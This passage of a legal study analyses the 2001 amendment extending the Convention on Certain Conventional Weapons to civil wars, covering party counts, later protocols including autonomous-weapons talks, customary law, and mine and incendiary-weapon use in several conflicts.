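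The depositary's list is good evidence that a state has deposited an acceptance, but weaker evidence that the amendment binds it. The depositary receives and circulates documents but has no power to decide what they mean. When Canada objected to Palestine's accession to the Convention in January 2015, it described the depositary's role as technical and administrative, and maintained that legal questions about such documents were for the parties to determine.

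### Why the counts differ

Published totals of parties to the amendment differ. The depositary and UNODA both count ninety, while the Dutch database Verdragenbank listed 89 in September 2026. The Dutch database omits Lesotho, apparently by oversight. Lesotho joined the Convention in 2000 and accepted the amendment on 25 April 2016. Ninety is the better figure because the depositary's list is the authoritative one for deposits.

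A third total is harder to explain. *Convention prohibiting Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), amended Article 1, 2001*, a page of Red Cross treaty data on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, gives 94 parties without naming them. Adding all fifteen silent newcomers under Article 40 to the depositary's ninety would give 105. Perhaps the compilers counted a few of the fifteen and missed the rest, or included some states by mistake, but there is no way to tell without the names.

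The choice between 90 and 105 matters more than the stray four because it depends on a legal question. The share of the Convention's parties that have accepted the wider scope is 70 per cent if the count is 90 and 82 per cent if it is 105.

### One attack in four states

The earlier example of a government aircraft dropping an incendiary bomb on a rebel-held ammunition depot in a crowded town shows the consequences of each position towards the amendment. The states below illustrate these positions, assuming that those belonging to the Convention have also accepted Protocol III and that none has made a voluntary promise about civil wars.

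| The state where the war takes place | Does Protocol III ban the government's attack? | Does it ban the same attack by the rebels? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the amendment, like India | Yes | Yes, through paragraph 3 |
| Joined before 2004 and never accepted, like Pakistan | No | No |
| Joined in 2009 and said nothing, like Kazakhstan | Yes, if the Article 40 presumption applies | Yes, on the same condition |
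| Never joined the Convention, like Myanmar | No | No |

In the second and fourth states, a lawyer would have to rely on customary law to show that the attack was unlawful. She would have to argue about the effects of the bombing, for instance that the fire was bound to kill civilians in numbers far out of proportion to the depot's military value. In the first state, she would only have to show that an aircraft had dropped an incendiary weapon on a target among civilians.

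The longest argument would probably be over the third state. The victims' lawyer would cite Article 40(5), and the government would reply that it is not on the UN's list. The Convention has no court to decide between them. The government could remove the doubt at any time by sending the Secretary-General a note accepting or rejecting the amendment.

A voluntary declaration like Israel's would change the answer for the government in the second row, but not for the rebels. The attack would also not breach the Convention in a state that had accepted the amendment but not Protocol III. UNODA counts 117 parties to Protocol III, eleven fewer than to the Convention.

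### A coalition under different versions

States fighting in the same coalition may not all be bound by the amendment. France sent forces to Mali in January 2013 at the Malian government's request, and troops from Chad fought beside them against jihadist groups in the north. France had accepted the amendment in 2002. Mali belonged to the Convention but had not accepted the amendment, and Chad had never joined the Convention.

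If French, Malian and Chadian forces had planned an incendiary air strike on a depot in a northern town, Protocol III would have barred the French pilots from carrying it out, but not the Malian or Chadian pilots. Nothing suggests that any of the three considered such a strike.

Paragraph 3 does not remove the difference, even though it binds "each party to the conflict" when the fighting takes place on the territory of a party to the Convention. Chad was a party to the conflict, but a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, although it can impose them on a rebel group. If Mali had accepted the amendment and Protocol III, the ban would have covered the jihadists in the north but not the Chadian troops helping to fight them.

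The ban would still have applied to France if it had directed the operation without carrying out the strike itself, because an order from a French officer would have been France's own conduct. Merely refuelling a Malian bomber would not have made France responsible under Protocol III. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for helping another only if the act is unlawful for the state that carries it out, and Mali would not have been breaching the protocol. The help could still have been unlawful if the attack broke customary law, for example because it was indiscriminate.

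The coalition that Saudi Arabia led into Yemen in March 2015 was more mixed. Kuwait had accepted the amendment in 2013. Jordan and Morocco had joined the Convention before the amendment and had not accepted it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had joined after the amendment without saying whether they accepted it, and Egypt and Sudan had signed the Convention but not ratified it. Yemen was not a party, and paragraph 3 applies only to conflicts on a party's territory, so even the coalition members that had accepted the amendment could not rely on that paragraph to bind the Houthi forces they were fighting.

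When members of a coalition are bound by different rules, a commander can apply the strictest member's rules to everyone, or give each contingent only the tasks that its own law allows. NATO members have long worked around a similar split over the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States never joined. The arrangement is workable between allies who trust one another's legal advice, but it gives civilians less certainty, because the rule that protects a town may depend on which country's aircraft is overhead.

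### Russia's warning

According to the United Nations summary record, Russia's delegate in 2001, Skotnikov, did not want a split in which some parties kept the old text while only a few accepted the new one. He also warned against provisions that might discourage new states from joining.

The predicted split has lasted for more than twenty years, but the states that kept the old version are now the minority, the reverse of what Skotnikov expected. Russia helped to prolong the split by not accepting the amendment until 2007, after 49 other states had done so. A small part of that delay may have been clerical, since the depositary had to correct the official Russian text of the amendment and did so only in February 2006.

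There is no sign that the amendment deterred states from joining the Convention, which had 88 parties when Skotnikov spoke and has gained 40 since. It seems unlikely that more would have joined without the amendment, because a new party can decline it with a single sentence and apparently none has.

Having two versions of this article also causes fewer problems than having two versions of most treaties would. Paragraph 1 repeats the old scope, so the same protocols would apply in a war between India and Pakistan under either text. The versions differ only in civil wars, which are mainly between a government and its own rebels, and both sides are bound by whatever that government has accepted. Russia's objection would have been much stronger against an amendment that changed what states owed each other in battle.

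The Convention had never been uniform. Its parties had been choosing their protocols since 1980, so a lawyer advising on a joint operation already had to check which ones each ally had accepted. The amendment added one more item to check. Its main drawback is the uncertainty about the fifteen states that joined later without saying whether they accepted it. A clause stating that any state joining after a certain date joins the Convention as amended would have prevented this.

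### Other ways to bring an amendment into force

Under the twenty-acceptance rule, the amendment entered into force less than two and a half years after its adoption. A change to another 1980 treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, took far longer to enter into force. That treaty originally dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport. In July 2005 its parties agreed to extend its protection duties to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. Like the weapons amendment, this change applied a treaty about dealings between states to what happens inside each of them.

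The nuclear amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties to the original treaty, so every state that joined the treaty without accepting the amendment made that threshold harder to reach. By 2016 the treaty had 152 parties, and 102 acceptances were necessary. The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. The United States had deposited its acceptance only in July 2015.

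A two-thirds rule would have delayed the weapons amendment too. Judging by when states joined the Convention and accepted the amendment, acceptances would first have reached two thirds with Georgia's in June 2009, five years later than under the actual rule.

Despite the long wait, the nuclear amendment also binds only the states that accept it. A high threshold assures a government that it will not pay for new guards and fences while most others do nothing. It also gives diplomats a target to campaign for, as they did at the nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016. A low threshold suited the weapons amendment better, because accepting it required almost no spending, and a government's restraint towards its own rebels keeps its value even if a neighbour shows none.

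Shipping treaties go further and count silence as consent. The 1960 version of the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea required two thirds of the parties to accept a change expressly, and no amendment adopted from 1966 onwards entered into force. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. Once two thirds of the governments present and voting adopt a change, parties have a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The change then counts as accepted unless more than a third of the parties have objected, or parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months later, except for states that objected.

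This procedure is much faster and binds many more states. Governments used it in December 2002, a year after the weapons amendment, to adopt security rules for ships and ports. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, six weeks after the weapons amendment, and bound every party that had not objected. The weapons amendment then bound twenty-one states.

The parties to the weapons Convention could not have used tacit acceptance in 2001 without first amending Article 8, and they might not have wanted to. The shipping treaty reserves tacit acceptance for technical matters and requires express acceptance for changes to its main articles. Applying weapon rules to civil wars is much closer to changing a main article than to settling a technical matter. Many parliaments would also object to a new duty of that importance arising from a government's silence.

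Under tacit acceptance, a state could still refuse the amendment, but one that did nothing would be bound by it. Monaco and Nauru would almost certainly be bound today, and Pakistan, to stay out, would have had to object openly to a change it had supported in Geneva.

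## Whether later protocols inherit the wider scope

Paragraph 7 of amended Article 1 lets the drafters of each new protocol decide whether it covers civil wars. Paragraphs 2 to 6 "shall not prejudice additional Protocols adopted after 1 January 2002", and those protocols may "apply, exclude or modify" their scope in relation to the article. The parties adopted no protocol in the eleven days between the amendment and that date, so the clause covers every protocol adopted since the amendment. Pakistan could therefore stay outside the amendment and still take on its wider scope by accepting a later protocol that covers civil wars.

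A new protocol that applies the wider scope covers civil wars and binds both sides, as the older protocols now do, while one that excludes it covers only the conflicts in the 1980 text. Drafters can also modify the scope, for example by covering civil wars but placing duties only on governments, or by restoring the test of territorial control that the 2001 text left out.

### The disagreement over future protocols

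In December 2001 Canada, Mexico, South Africa and Australia wanted the wider scope to apply to new protocols unless the parties decided otherwise, according to the United Nations summary records. New Zealand took much the same view. Argentina, Sweden and the ICRC wanted it to apply to future protocols and mentioned no exception.

Israel wanted a new protocol to cover civil wars only if its text specifically provided for that. Russia asked the parties to determine the scope of each protocol separately. Pakistan said the decision should depend on the needs of each new instrument, and China feared that an automatic extension would hinder the adoption of new protocols. Cuba, India and Bangladesh did not want the amendment to constrain later negotiations.

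Most of these governments accepted that negotiators could give a new protocol whatever scope they agreed on, but they disagreed about the default. The parties decide by consensus, so if new protocols cover civil wars by default, a government that wants an exception has to persuade every other party to write one in. Otherwise, a government that wants to include civil wars has to do the persuading. Under either default, a dissatisfied government can still block the whole protocol. The default matters most when negotiators run out of time or leave scope out of the text to avoid an argument.

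Cummings said that the United States delegation was flexible about the default, largely because later review conferences could expand or restrict the scope of new protocols. Australia, Brazil and the Republic of Korea each expected the delegations to find a suitable formula.

The agreed wording does not clearly set a default. Its phrase "shall not prejudice" is close to Cuba's request that the conference not "prejudice the scope" of additional protocols. The three verbs that follow gave each side something it could accept.

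### A protocol without a scope clause

Suppose the parties adopt a protocol that bans a certain kind of drone, and its text does not mention civil wars. Paragraph 7 can be read either way on whether the ban would apply in them. It allows later protocols to "exclude" the wider scope, which implies that the scope covers them by default, since otherwise they would hardly need to exclude it. But it also allows them to "apply" the wider scope, which would be redundant if they were already covered.

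Maresca reads the clause as leaving the scope of later protocols to be decided case by case. This reading fits what Russia and Pakistan had asked for and describes what negotiators are supposed to do, but it leaves open what happens if they fail to decide.

When Mexico accepted the amendment in May 2003, it declared its understanding that paragraph 7 "does not prejudice the applicability of future protocols" to civil wars, according to the text in Verdragenbank. It also reserved the right to take whatever position best suits its interests when negotiating those protocols. In Geneva, Mexico had wanted new protocols to cover civil wars unless they expressly stated otherwise. The declaration, which gives only one government's view, may repeat that position, or it may mean only that paragraph 7 does not stop a protocol from covering civil wars, which nobody disputes.

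Later protocols probably inherit the wider scope. Paragraph 2 covers the Convention's "annexed Protocols" without limiting them to those that existed in 2001. Article 4(5), in the ICRC's edition of the treaty, makes a protocol an integral part of the Convention for every state it binds. Paragraph 7 allows negotiators to depart from the general rule, but if they have not done so, no other rule is available. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent because it also takes its scope from Article 1.

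Israel might object that this reading creates the default it opposed in 2001. The objection has some force because the negotiating record can help interpret an ambiguous treaty. But the record shows only that the delegations disagreed, which is a weak reason to set aside the general wording of paragraph 2.

Even on this reading, a protocol without a scope clause would cover civil wars only in states that have accepted the amendment. It would cover one in India, which has accepted it, but not one in Pakistan, where the 1980 text still applies. Negotiators can avoid this difference by writing the scope into the protocol.

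### The protocol on explosive remnants of war

The parties applied the wider scope to the first protocol they adopted after the amendment, Protocol V of 28 November 2003. It requires the sides in a conflict to record the munitions they use, as far as practicable, and later to clear unexploded ones from territory they control. Its Article 1 applies it to situations resulting from the conflicts in paragraphs 1 to 6 of the Convention's Article 1, "as amended on 21 December 2001". It therefore covers civil wars and includes the rule that binds armed groups and the assurances about sovereignty and legal status. Because the parties adopted the protocol by consensus, the governments that had insisted on deciding case by case must have been willing to include civil wars here.

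Pakistan accepted Protocol V in 2009 without accepting the amendment. A government in this position might argue that the protocol does not bind it in a civil war, because the version of Article 1 it accepted still limits the Convention "and its annexed Protocols" to the conflicts covered in 1980. It could add that nobody should be able to impose an amendment on it through a protocol about something else.

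This argument is weak because Pakistan accepted the scope clause when it accepted the protocol. A treaty can borrow wording from another instrument without requiring its parties to join that instrument. The 1980 version of Article 1 did this when it defined wars of liberation by reference to Additional Protocol I, which neither Pakistan nor the United States has ratified. The amendment was also not yet in force for any state when the parties adopted Protocol V, which suggests that the drafters were borrowing its wording and did not intend the clause to depend on each state's acceptance of the amendment.

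Amended Protocol II is an even better precedent, because its own scope clause covered civil wars while the 1980 version of Article 1 still applied to every party. The old article therefore cannot prevent Protocol V from covering them either.

If Pakistani artillery shells a village held by the Pakistani Taliban and some of the shells fail to explode, Protocol V requires the army to record what it fired and where, as far as practicable. After the fighting ends, whoever controls the village must clear the shells. If that is the Taliban, the army must help where feasible. The Taliban have the same duties for their own munitions. In a civil war, Pakistan therefore has a treaty duty to deal with its unexploded shells, but still has no duty under Protocol III to refrain from incendiary attacks.

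A later draft protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, appears to have used the same cross-reference to paragraphs 1 to 6. It failed at the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011. About fifty governments opposed it, mainly because it would have allowed munitions that a separate 2008 treaty prohibits, and its scope was not the reason it failed. Each party to the 2008 treaty promises never to use cluster munitions "under any circumstances". This promise covers a government's conduct in a civil war without a special scope clause, but it places no direct duty on rebels.

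### The 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

The next protocol, if there is one, will probably deal with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention. The parties' Group of Governmental Experts met formally on the subject for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. Its chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the results in September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it did not have to decide whether the instrument should be a protocol.

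The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, did not settle this question either. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the proposal's supporters weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. One version provided for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and the next dropped the presumption. By 3:30 a.m. they had also removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

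The experts will continue drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The parties left it to the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

The legal form matters for civil wars because paragraph 7 concerns only "additional Protocols". If the parties settle for a political declaration or guidelines, amended Article 1 will not make them binding on governments or armed groups. That outcome would suit Russia, which at the preparatory meeting saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

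Pakistan told the November conference that the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Yet a new protocol would not cover a civil war in Pakistan unless it had its own scope clause.

### Civil wars and armed groups in the experts' draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft of 18 December 2025, mentions internal conflicts once. It affirms that international humanitarian law applies to armed conflict, "whether international or non-international", and governs all weapons, including future ones. This restates existing law and does not extend the draft's new rules to internal conflicts, although a lawyer could cite it as a sign that the drafters had both kinds of conflict in mind.

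A bracketed phrase in the draft relates more directly to scope, because it would place the description of autonomous weapons "within the scope of the application of the CCW" (the Convention). In a protocol, these words would refer back to Article 1, which has different versions in force for India and Pakistan.

The draft refers to armed groups only by the general term "parties to armed conflict". It recognises that such parties have obligations under humanitarian law and remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons. Several of the main prohibitions do not specify whom they bind. For example, "it is prohibited" to use an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Paragraph 3 of amended Article 1 could extend a rule worded this way to armed groups.

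The draft addresses its practical safeguards to states, mostly as recommendations. States should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. They should also restrict where and how long it operates, test it, and train the people who use it. The rule against making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law also names only states.

The phrase "in all circumstances" in one of the prohibitions would not be enough to extend it to civil wars. The incendiary weapons protocol has contained the same words since 1980, and it did not apply in civil wars until the amendment.

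The draft relies on governments to control private persons. States must take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". Amended Protocol II has a similar rule, and in 2001 South Africa proposed extending it to the whole Convention. Such a rule would require a government to try to stop rebels from misusing autonomous weapons, but it would achieve little in areas where the government had lost control.

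The experts may have changed these provisions before they finished. They had agreed on the December wording only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text. UNODA lists another version from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report, from July and September. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that the final text lacked important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch's summary of the final elements included humanitarian law and accountability but did not mention internal conflicts or armed groups.

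### Wording that would bind rebels

The ICRC (2026) warned in an August working paper that armed groups as well as states might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people. A rebel group could, for example, fit commercial drones with software that identifies and attacks soldiers. The table shows how the form of a new instrument would affect each side in such a war, assuming the government has accepted the instrument.

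| Form of the instrument | Government that accepted the 2001 amendment | Government that did not | Rebels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding text | No new treaty duties | No new treaty duties | No new treaty duties |
| Protocol without a scope clause | Probably bound | Not bound | Bound only if the government is |
| Protocol that covers civil wars, like Protocol V | Bound | Bound | Bound by rules addressed to every party |
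| Protocol that excludes civil wars | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |

The safest way to extend a later protocol to internal armed conflicts would be to copy the cross-reference in Protocol V or write out the full scope, as Amended Protocol II does. Either clause would bind Pakistan and Israel in their own civil wars if they accepted the protocol. The drafters would also have to write "each party to the conflict" instead of "States" in every rule meant for rebels, and "shall" instead of "should" in every rule meant to be binding.

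An armed group can follow some of the draft's safeguards, such as confining a drone to a fixed area and keeping a means of switching it off, but few groups could carry out the legal reviews and realistic simulations that the draft recommends to states. Since paragraph 7 allows a protocol to modify the wider scope, the drafters could apply the simpler safeguards to every party and the rest only to governments.

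The ICRC is also concerned about criminals and terrorists using such weapons outside armed conflict. A protocol that took its scope from Article 1 would not cover this use, because paragraph 2 excludes violence that falls short of armed conflict. To limit the supply to criminals, the drafters would have to make the rules on manufacture and transfer apply in peacetime too. Austria understands parts of the mines protocol to apply in this way.

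None of the November disputes over wording that Løvold describes concerned civil wars. Russia and the United States resisted committing to any binding rules, and Løvold concludes that governments serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. Amended Article 1 would not apply to a separate treaty, so the treaty's drafters would have to write their own clauses on civil wars and armed groups. However, they would no longer need Russia's agreement to adopt those clauses.

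## What the extension changed in law and in practice

Customary law arguably banned the same weapons in civil wars already, so the parties may not have needed to amend the Convention in 2001. If it did, Pakistan and the other states that never accepted the amendment have avoided few obligations, and the bans apply even in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Convention. The argument depends mainly on a 1995 court decision and a 2005 ICRC study.

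### The argument from custom

The decision is the *Tadić* ruling, which also supplied the test for an armed conflict. In a passage on weapons that Boothby quotes, the appeals judges argued from principle that what is "inhumane, and consequently proscribed, in international wars" must also be inadmissible in civil strife.

The judges in Tadić supported their principle only with evidence about chemical weapons, above all the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, in March 1988. Other governments condemned the use of gas as unlawful, and Iraq denied the charge instead of claiming a right to gas its own citizens. Nobody had accused Tadić of using a forbidden weapon, so the judges did not need the principle to decide his case. They also said that the rules of international wars had not entered civil wars by a "full and mechanical transplant", and that only the general essence of those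 rules applied, without the detail. A ban on poison gas would clearly still apply under this limit, but a rule that a mine must contain eight grams of iron probably would not.

Two months after the ruling, an international conference of governments and Red Cross societies asked the ICRC to report on the customary rules for international and internal armed conflicts. The ICRC wanted to know which rules applied where no treaty did, including where the state concerned had not joined the relevant treaty. According to the ICRC's *Twenty years on* (2025), the researchers analysed what states did and whether they believed the law required it (*opinio juris*).

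The study appeared in 2005 and has seventeen rules on weapons, including rules on every type of weapon that the Convention then regulated. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) state in *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)*, a chapter of the study reissued online, that practice has established the ban on these lasers as customary law in both international and internal conflicts. However, the editors considered the duty to record where mines lie only arguably customary in civil wars.

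### The American objections and the reply

In November 2006 the chief lawyers of the State Department and the Pentagon, John Bellinger and William Haynes, sent the ICRC a critique of the study's method. They thought the study relied too much on military manuals and official statements and too little on what armed forces do in operations. They also objected that it gave weight to statements by the ICRC itself and by campaign groups, and too little weight to the practice of "specially affected" states, by which they mainly meant those with the most experience of war.

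Their most serious objection concerned *opinio juris*. A government may put a rule in its manual because a treaty requires it or because the rule is good policy. In either case, the manual does not show that the government thinks customary law would bind it anyway.

For example, armies may have avoided expanding bullets for a century because of a legal duty or only because of a mechanical problem. Boothby cites Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, who pointed out that armies used fully jacketed bullets both before and after they renounced expanding ones in 1899, mainly because other bullets did not work reliably in military weapons.

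Jean-Marie Henckaerts, one of the study's editors, replied in 2007 that a manual counts as practice because it is an official instruction to troops, and that the study had also considered operations. He said it had recorded campaign groups' statements but had not used them to establish that a rule was customary. He also defended the study's view that dense and consistent practice usually shows the belief behind it (*opinio juris*), so separate proof is seldom necessary. *Tadić* partly supports him on manuals. The judges had found it almost impossible to establish how troops behave in the field, because armies restrict access and put out misleading reports, and had relied mainly on official statements, manuals and court decisions.

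The American objections are much weaker against some of the weapon rules than against others. No government claims a right to blind enemy soldiers permanently or to wound them with fragments that a surgeon cannot find. The study counted the states that had been developing blinding lasers as specially affected, and those states had joined the consensus on the ban in 1995. The objections are stronger where a rule is detailed or where armies regularly use the weapon.

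Boothby adds that fewer states had accepted the Convention's protocols for internal conflicts than for international ones, so there was less practice from which a customary rule could develop. The amendment had been in force for less than a year when the ICRC's study came out, and Boothby counted 75 acceptances in 2012. His doubts about the ICRC's customary rules include those it based on the extension itself.

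This last point also weakens the claim that the amendment was unnecessary, because if the ICRC used the amendment as evidence of custom, that custom cannot be used to show that the amendment was superfluous. Without the amendment, a lawyer who argued in 2005 that custom banned blinding lasers in civil wars would have had to explain why governments had written a protocol on those lasers ten years earlier and left civil wars out. The amendment removed that objection for every state, including those outside the Convention, such as Myanmar, where this may be its only legal effect.

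### What the treaty adds to custom

Even if every rule in the ICRC's study is correct, the treaty restricts some weapons more than those rules do. The table compares the two for a civil war in a state that has accepted the amendment and the relevant protocols.

| Weapon | Customary rule in the 2005 study | What the treaty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable fragments | No use | Almost nothing beyond certainty |
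| Blinding lasers | No use | A ban on transfers, and precautions with other lasers |
| Incendiary weapons | Particular care to spare civilians; no use against people if a less harmful weapon is feasible | An absolute ban on air-delivered attacks on targets among civilians |
| Mines and booby-traps | Particular care with mines; no booby-traps on protected objects or on objects likely to attract civilians | Detailed rules on detectability, self-destruction, fencing and records |

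The extension added modestly to the rules on lasers. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids its parties to transfer such weapons to "any State or non-State entity", which includes rebels. It also requires them to take precautions, including training, so that other laser systems, such as rangefinders, do not blind people. The transfer ban probably never depended on the amendment, since the supplying state is often at peace.

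The Convention adds a great deal to customary law on mines, but its mine rules seldom depend on the 2001 amendment to apply in civil wars, because Amended Protocol II already covered those wars. The amendment matters for mines only where a state has accepted the original 1980 mines protocol but not Amended Protocol II. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the international campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, names Cuba as one such state. Cuba accepted the amendment in 2007.

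The amendment added most to the law on incendiary weapons. Customary law requires an attacker to weigh the danger to civilians, whereas Protocol III bans air-delivered incendiary attacks on military targets within a concentration of civilians, however small the expected harm. Customary law is stricter in one respect, because it limits the use of incendiary weapons against enemy soldiers and Protocol III does not.

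The United States evidently thought the treaty rule went further than existing law. When it accepted Protocol III in January 2009, on the same day as the amendment, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Its usual example was a store of biological agents, which great heat might destroy but an ordinary bomb might scatter. The reservation replaces the absolute ban with something like the customary test, and more than a dozen European governments objected to it. The reservation and the objections would have made little sense if the protocol had only repeated customary law.

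### Criminal liability

The amendment does not make the use of any weapon a crime. Among the Convention's protocols, only Amended Protocol II requires governments to punish individuals. Its Article 14 requires penal sanctions for people who break the protocol's rules in an armed conflict and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. For weapons covered by the other protocols, a prosecutor must rely on national law or the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court.

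The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court originally listed no weapon crimes for civil wars. On 10 June 2010, at a review conference in Kampala, its parties added three: using poison or poisoned weapons, using poisonous gas and similar substances, and using expanding bullets. All three were already crimes under the Statute in wars between states, and the Convention regulates none of these weapons.

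The Kampala text describes the new crimes as violations "within the established framework of international law". Boothby reads this to mean that the conduct was already criminal, even for soldiers whose own state never ratified the change. He thinks this claim is uncontroversial for poison and gas but much harder to make for expanding bullets. Britain's 2004 military manual, for example, did not list expanding bullets among the weapons prohibited in internal conflicts. The parties wanted the crime to cover only bullets that uselessly aggravate suffering. They put that limit in the preamble to the resolution, and Boothby warns that a court might not read it into the crime itself.

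In December 2017 the parties to the Rome Statute added the use of biological weapons, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers to its list of war crimes, in both international and internal conflicts. The bans on the last two come directly from the Convention's protocols. Belgium, which led the effort, had also proposed adding anti-personnel mines, but these were dropped during the negotiation.

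States accept each of these amendments separately. In 2025 only forty-odd of the Court's about 125 members had ratified the 2010 amendment, and twenty-odd had ratified each of the 2017 ones. If a member has not accepted an amendment, the Court may not try the new crime when that member's nationals commit it or when it takes place on that member's territory. The Court has not yet convicted anyone of using a prohibited weapon.

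The Statute does not mention incendiary weapons, although the amendment extended the rule on them more than any other weapon rule. If a government pilot bombs the rebel depot in the earlier example, a state bound by the amendment and Protocol III has broken the treaty, but the pilot has committed no crime under the Statute merely by using the weapon. In a war between states, a prosecutor could instead charge the pilot with launching an attack whose harm to civilians was clearly excessive. The Statute has no such crime for civil wars, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the pilot meant to attack the civilians rather than the depot.

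### Mines in Colombia and Myanmar

Battlefield reports may show whether the treaty applied in a given war and whether the sides obeyed it, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the amendment caused any obedience. Mines are the best-documented weapon in civil wars, but the evidence on them is nearly useless for judging the amendment's effect on compliance, because the amendment did not bring mines under the Convention in most of the states concerned. That evidence does show what happens when a treaty places duties on armed groups, which is the method the amendment copied.

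In Colombia the law clearly applied. The government accepted Amended Protocol II in 2000 and the amendment in 2009, and it is also party to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines completely. Guerrillas and their successors have laid improvised mines for decades, often on rural paths and usually without the fences and warning signs that the protocol requires. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the latest Landmine Monitor carried by ABC News, reports that armed groups in Colombia were still laying anti-personnel mines in the most recent reporting period. The army had destroyed its stockpile by 2004, before Colombia accepted the amendment, because the 1997 treaty required it.

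Myanmar has joined none of these treaties, so neither the army nor its opponents has treaty duties on mines. ICBL-CMC has recorded new mine use by the army every year since its first report in 1999. The army laid more mines after the coup of February 2021, mainly around its bases but also near phone towers and pipelines. Its opponents also lay mines, and photographs show that they captured Myanmar-made mines from the army in every month from January 2022 to August 2025.

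Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 545 people in Myanmar in 2022, 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*, a Burmese news report. The number fell to 1,891 in 2025 but was still the highest of any country. These counts are probably too low, since many incidents go unreported.

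Some of the army's conduct was unlawful even without a weapons treaty. ICBL-CMC found evidence that soldiers had forced civilians to walk ahead of them through mined areas, in effect to set off the mines. Common Article 3, which binds Myanmar, forbids such treatment. Since the government ignores this most basic rule for civil wars, a protocol on mines would probably not have changed its tactics.

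Armed groups laid mines in both countries, but only one of the two armies did. The same pattern appears in the wider figures. According to ABC News, the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor lists new use by non-government groups in Myanmar and twelve other countries: Colombia, India, Pakistan, Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo. It does not name the government of any of those twelve as a new user. The only governments it names are those of Myanmar, Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran.

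The acceptances listed in Verdragenbank do not help explain which groups use mines. Groups laid mines in the five countries that have accepted the amendment (Colombia, India, Benin, Burkina Faso and Niger) and in the seven that do not appear on its list. The 1997 treaty explains the governments' restraint better than the Convention does, since ten of the twelve, all but India and Pakistan, belong to it. The evidence from West and Central Africa is also thin. ICBL-CMC groups most of these countries together in its 2025 edition because incidents seem sporadic and researchers can seldom reach the places to check.

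### Incendiary weapons in Ukraine and Syria

Incendiary weapons are a better test of the amendment, though the evidence covers far fewer attacks. Most of it comes from Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that identifies the weapons from videos, photographs, witness accounts and remnants.

The war in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 is probably the clearest example of the amendment simplifying the law in a real conflict. It began as fighting between the government and armed groups in Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia supported the groups and at times sent its own troops. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor concluded in 2016 that a war between Russia and Ukraine had run alongside the internal one since July 2014 at the latest. Under the 1980 text, lawyers would have had to decide which of the two wars each attack belonged to before they could tell whether Protocol III applied. But both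 states had accepted that protocol in Soviet times and later the amendment, Ukraine in 2005 and Russia in 2007. The same rules therefore applied in both wars, and paragraph 3 extended them to the armed groups.

Less is known about whether the sides complied. Human Rights Watch found remnants of incendiary rockets in two towns in the east after the fighting of 2014, but could not establish who had fired them. The rockets were ground-launched, so only Protocol III's weaker rule for such weapons applied. Human Rights Watch has long criticised this rule because ground-launched weapons cause burns no less severe than those from air-dropped ones. It also objects that the protocol's definition of incendiary weapons excludes many white phosphorus munitions, which armies describe as smoke shells but which burn people just as badly. The amendment extended Protocol III to civil wars without changing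 the rule or the definition.

Anti-personnel mines were also used in eastern Ukraine. Landmine Monitor's editions from those years attribute new use to the Russian-backed groups. Amended Protocol II bound these groups because Ukraine had accepted it. The much heavier use since February 2022 is part of an international war, so it is not evidence of the amendment's effect.

Syria had never joined the Convention, so the treaty did not bind its air force, and paragraph 3 could not bind the rebels. Syrian aircraft began dropping incendiary bombs on opposition areas in late 2012. Russia, which had accepted both Protocol III and the amendment, joined the air campaign in September 2015. Russian pilots, unlike Syrian pilots flying over the same towns, were therefore absolutely banned from dropping incendiary weapons on targets among civilians.

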